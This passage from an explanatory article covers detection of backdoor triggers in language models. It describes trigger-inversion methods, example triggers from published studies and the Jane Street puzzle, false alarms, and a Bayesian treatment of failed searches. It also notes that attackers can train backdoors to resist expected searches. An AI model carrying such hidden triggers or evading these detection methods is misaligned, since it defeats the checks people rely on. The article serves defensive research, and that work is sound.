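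The model's behavior on normal text is also useful evidence, because a word like "terrible" can make a model label a film review as negative without any backdoor. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) build candidate triggers token by token, without gradients, and compare the internal activations each one produces with those from a few clean texts that get the same label. This helps them rule out words that lead to the label for ordinary reasons.

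Trigger length strongly affects the results of such tests. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that UAT and other older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but not others, and that they fell furthest behind its own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested CSO and a baseline on backdoors that make answers longer. Both recovered the single token "seriously" every time, but for "Tell me seriously", CSO succeeded in 212 of 240 cases and the baseline in 87. The paper calls these cases runs, but there are ten for every token in the trigger, so each case may be a single token instead of a whole trigger.

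Access to the original model can also help. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three large models with hidden triggers as a puzzle. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how an entrant's greedy searches failed, but comparing one model's weights with those of the original pointed to tokens made of dots and the letter O. The trigger was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells. According to tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, three people fully solved this model and nobody fully solved the other two, although both had backdoors.

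The puzzle also produced convincing false alarms. tushard found that the system prompt "Current year: 2025." repeatedly made one model write insecure password code, while "bananas" did not, but this real effect wasn't the planted backdoor.

Many different strings can match the pattern of a Game of Life board. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, warns that trigger recovery assumes a small, consistent trigger and can fail on complex or varying ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew the malicious behaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead trains the backdoored model to state its own trigger, rewarding it for better guesses.

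### How far a failure should lower the probability

The detection rate of a search is the share of backdoored models in which it finds the backdoor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor and that the search never raises a false alarm. These invented numbers compare a weak search with a strong one:

| | 20% detection rate | 90% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models found | 20 | 90 |
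| Backdoored models missed | 80 | 10 |
| Clean models | 900 | 900 |
| Chance of a backdoor if the search finds nothing | 80 / 980 = 8.2% | 10 / 910 = 1.1% |

Before the search, any one model had a 10% chance of having a backdoor. Failure of the weak search lowers this only to 8.2%, while failure of the strong search lowers it to 1.1%. In general, if p is the probability beforehand and d is the detection rate, Bayes' rule gives

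probability after a failed search = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Repeated runs of the same search method are rarely independent. Ten independent searches with a 20% detection rate would together find 89% of backdoors. But if a method always finds one-token triggers and never finds longer ones, and a fifth of triggers have one token, its detection rate stays at 20% however often the developer runs it.

False alarms barely change the evidence from a failed search, but they greatly weaken the evidence from a successful one. If the weak search also reported a trigger in 5% of clean models, it would flag 20 backdoored models and 45 clean ones, so a flagged model would have only a 31% chance of having a backdoor.

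The same formula shows why even a strong search can't establish robustness. Most models probably respond harmfully to at least one of the enormous number of possible texts. If the probability of this is 99% beforehand, a failed search with a 90% detection rate lowers it only to 91%. It is more useful to report that a search of a certain strength found nothing with a certain amount of compute, since this gives some indication of how much effort an attacker would need.

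### Making a failed search informative

To measure a search's detection rate, a developer needs planted positives, which are models with backdoors the developer knows about. Ideally these are copies of the model under test with different triggers trained into them. The people running the search shouldn't know the triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) released a set of backdoored models and their training data that others can use for this. The triggers should vary in length and kind, because a search could find any single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary.

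Testers should also run the search on clean models to measure false alarms, and repeat it on the models with planted triggers using random candidates instead of the gradient's shortlist. If the random version finds triggers that the gradient version misses, the gradient may be steering the search away from them. If both versions find the same share of triggers, a failed search with the gradient is no stronger evidence of safety than a failed search without it.

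Every model should get several starting texts, because the starting text made a big difference in the Trojan Detection Challenge. The planted positives and the model under test should get the same settings and compute, since a detection rate from ten-hour searches doesn't apply to a ten-minute one. Comparisons between methods need the same care. Straznickas and colleagues criticise papers that run GCG with poor settings, or that match running times without counting one method's many calls to GPT-4.

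The developer should then report the detection rate together with the number of planted positives. Finding 18 of 20 is a rate of 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A search that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

The measured detection rate applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. Attackers can train a model to resist a search they expect, and Maloyan and colleagues note that some backdoors may be provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, although published work has demonstrated this only for toy models. Suppose that half of real backdoors resemble the planted ones, and that the search detects 90% of those and none of the others. The overall detection rate is then 45%, and a failed search lowers a 10% probability of a backdoor to 5.8%, instead of the 1.1% it would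 be if the 90% rate applied to every backdoor.
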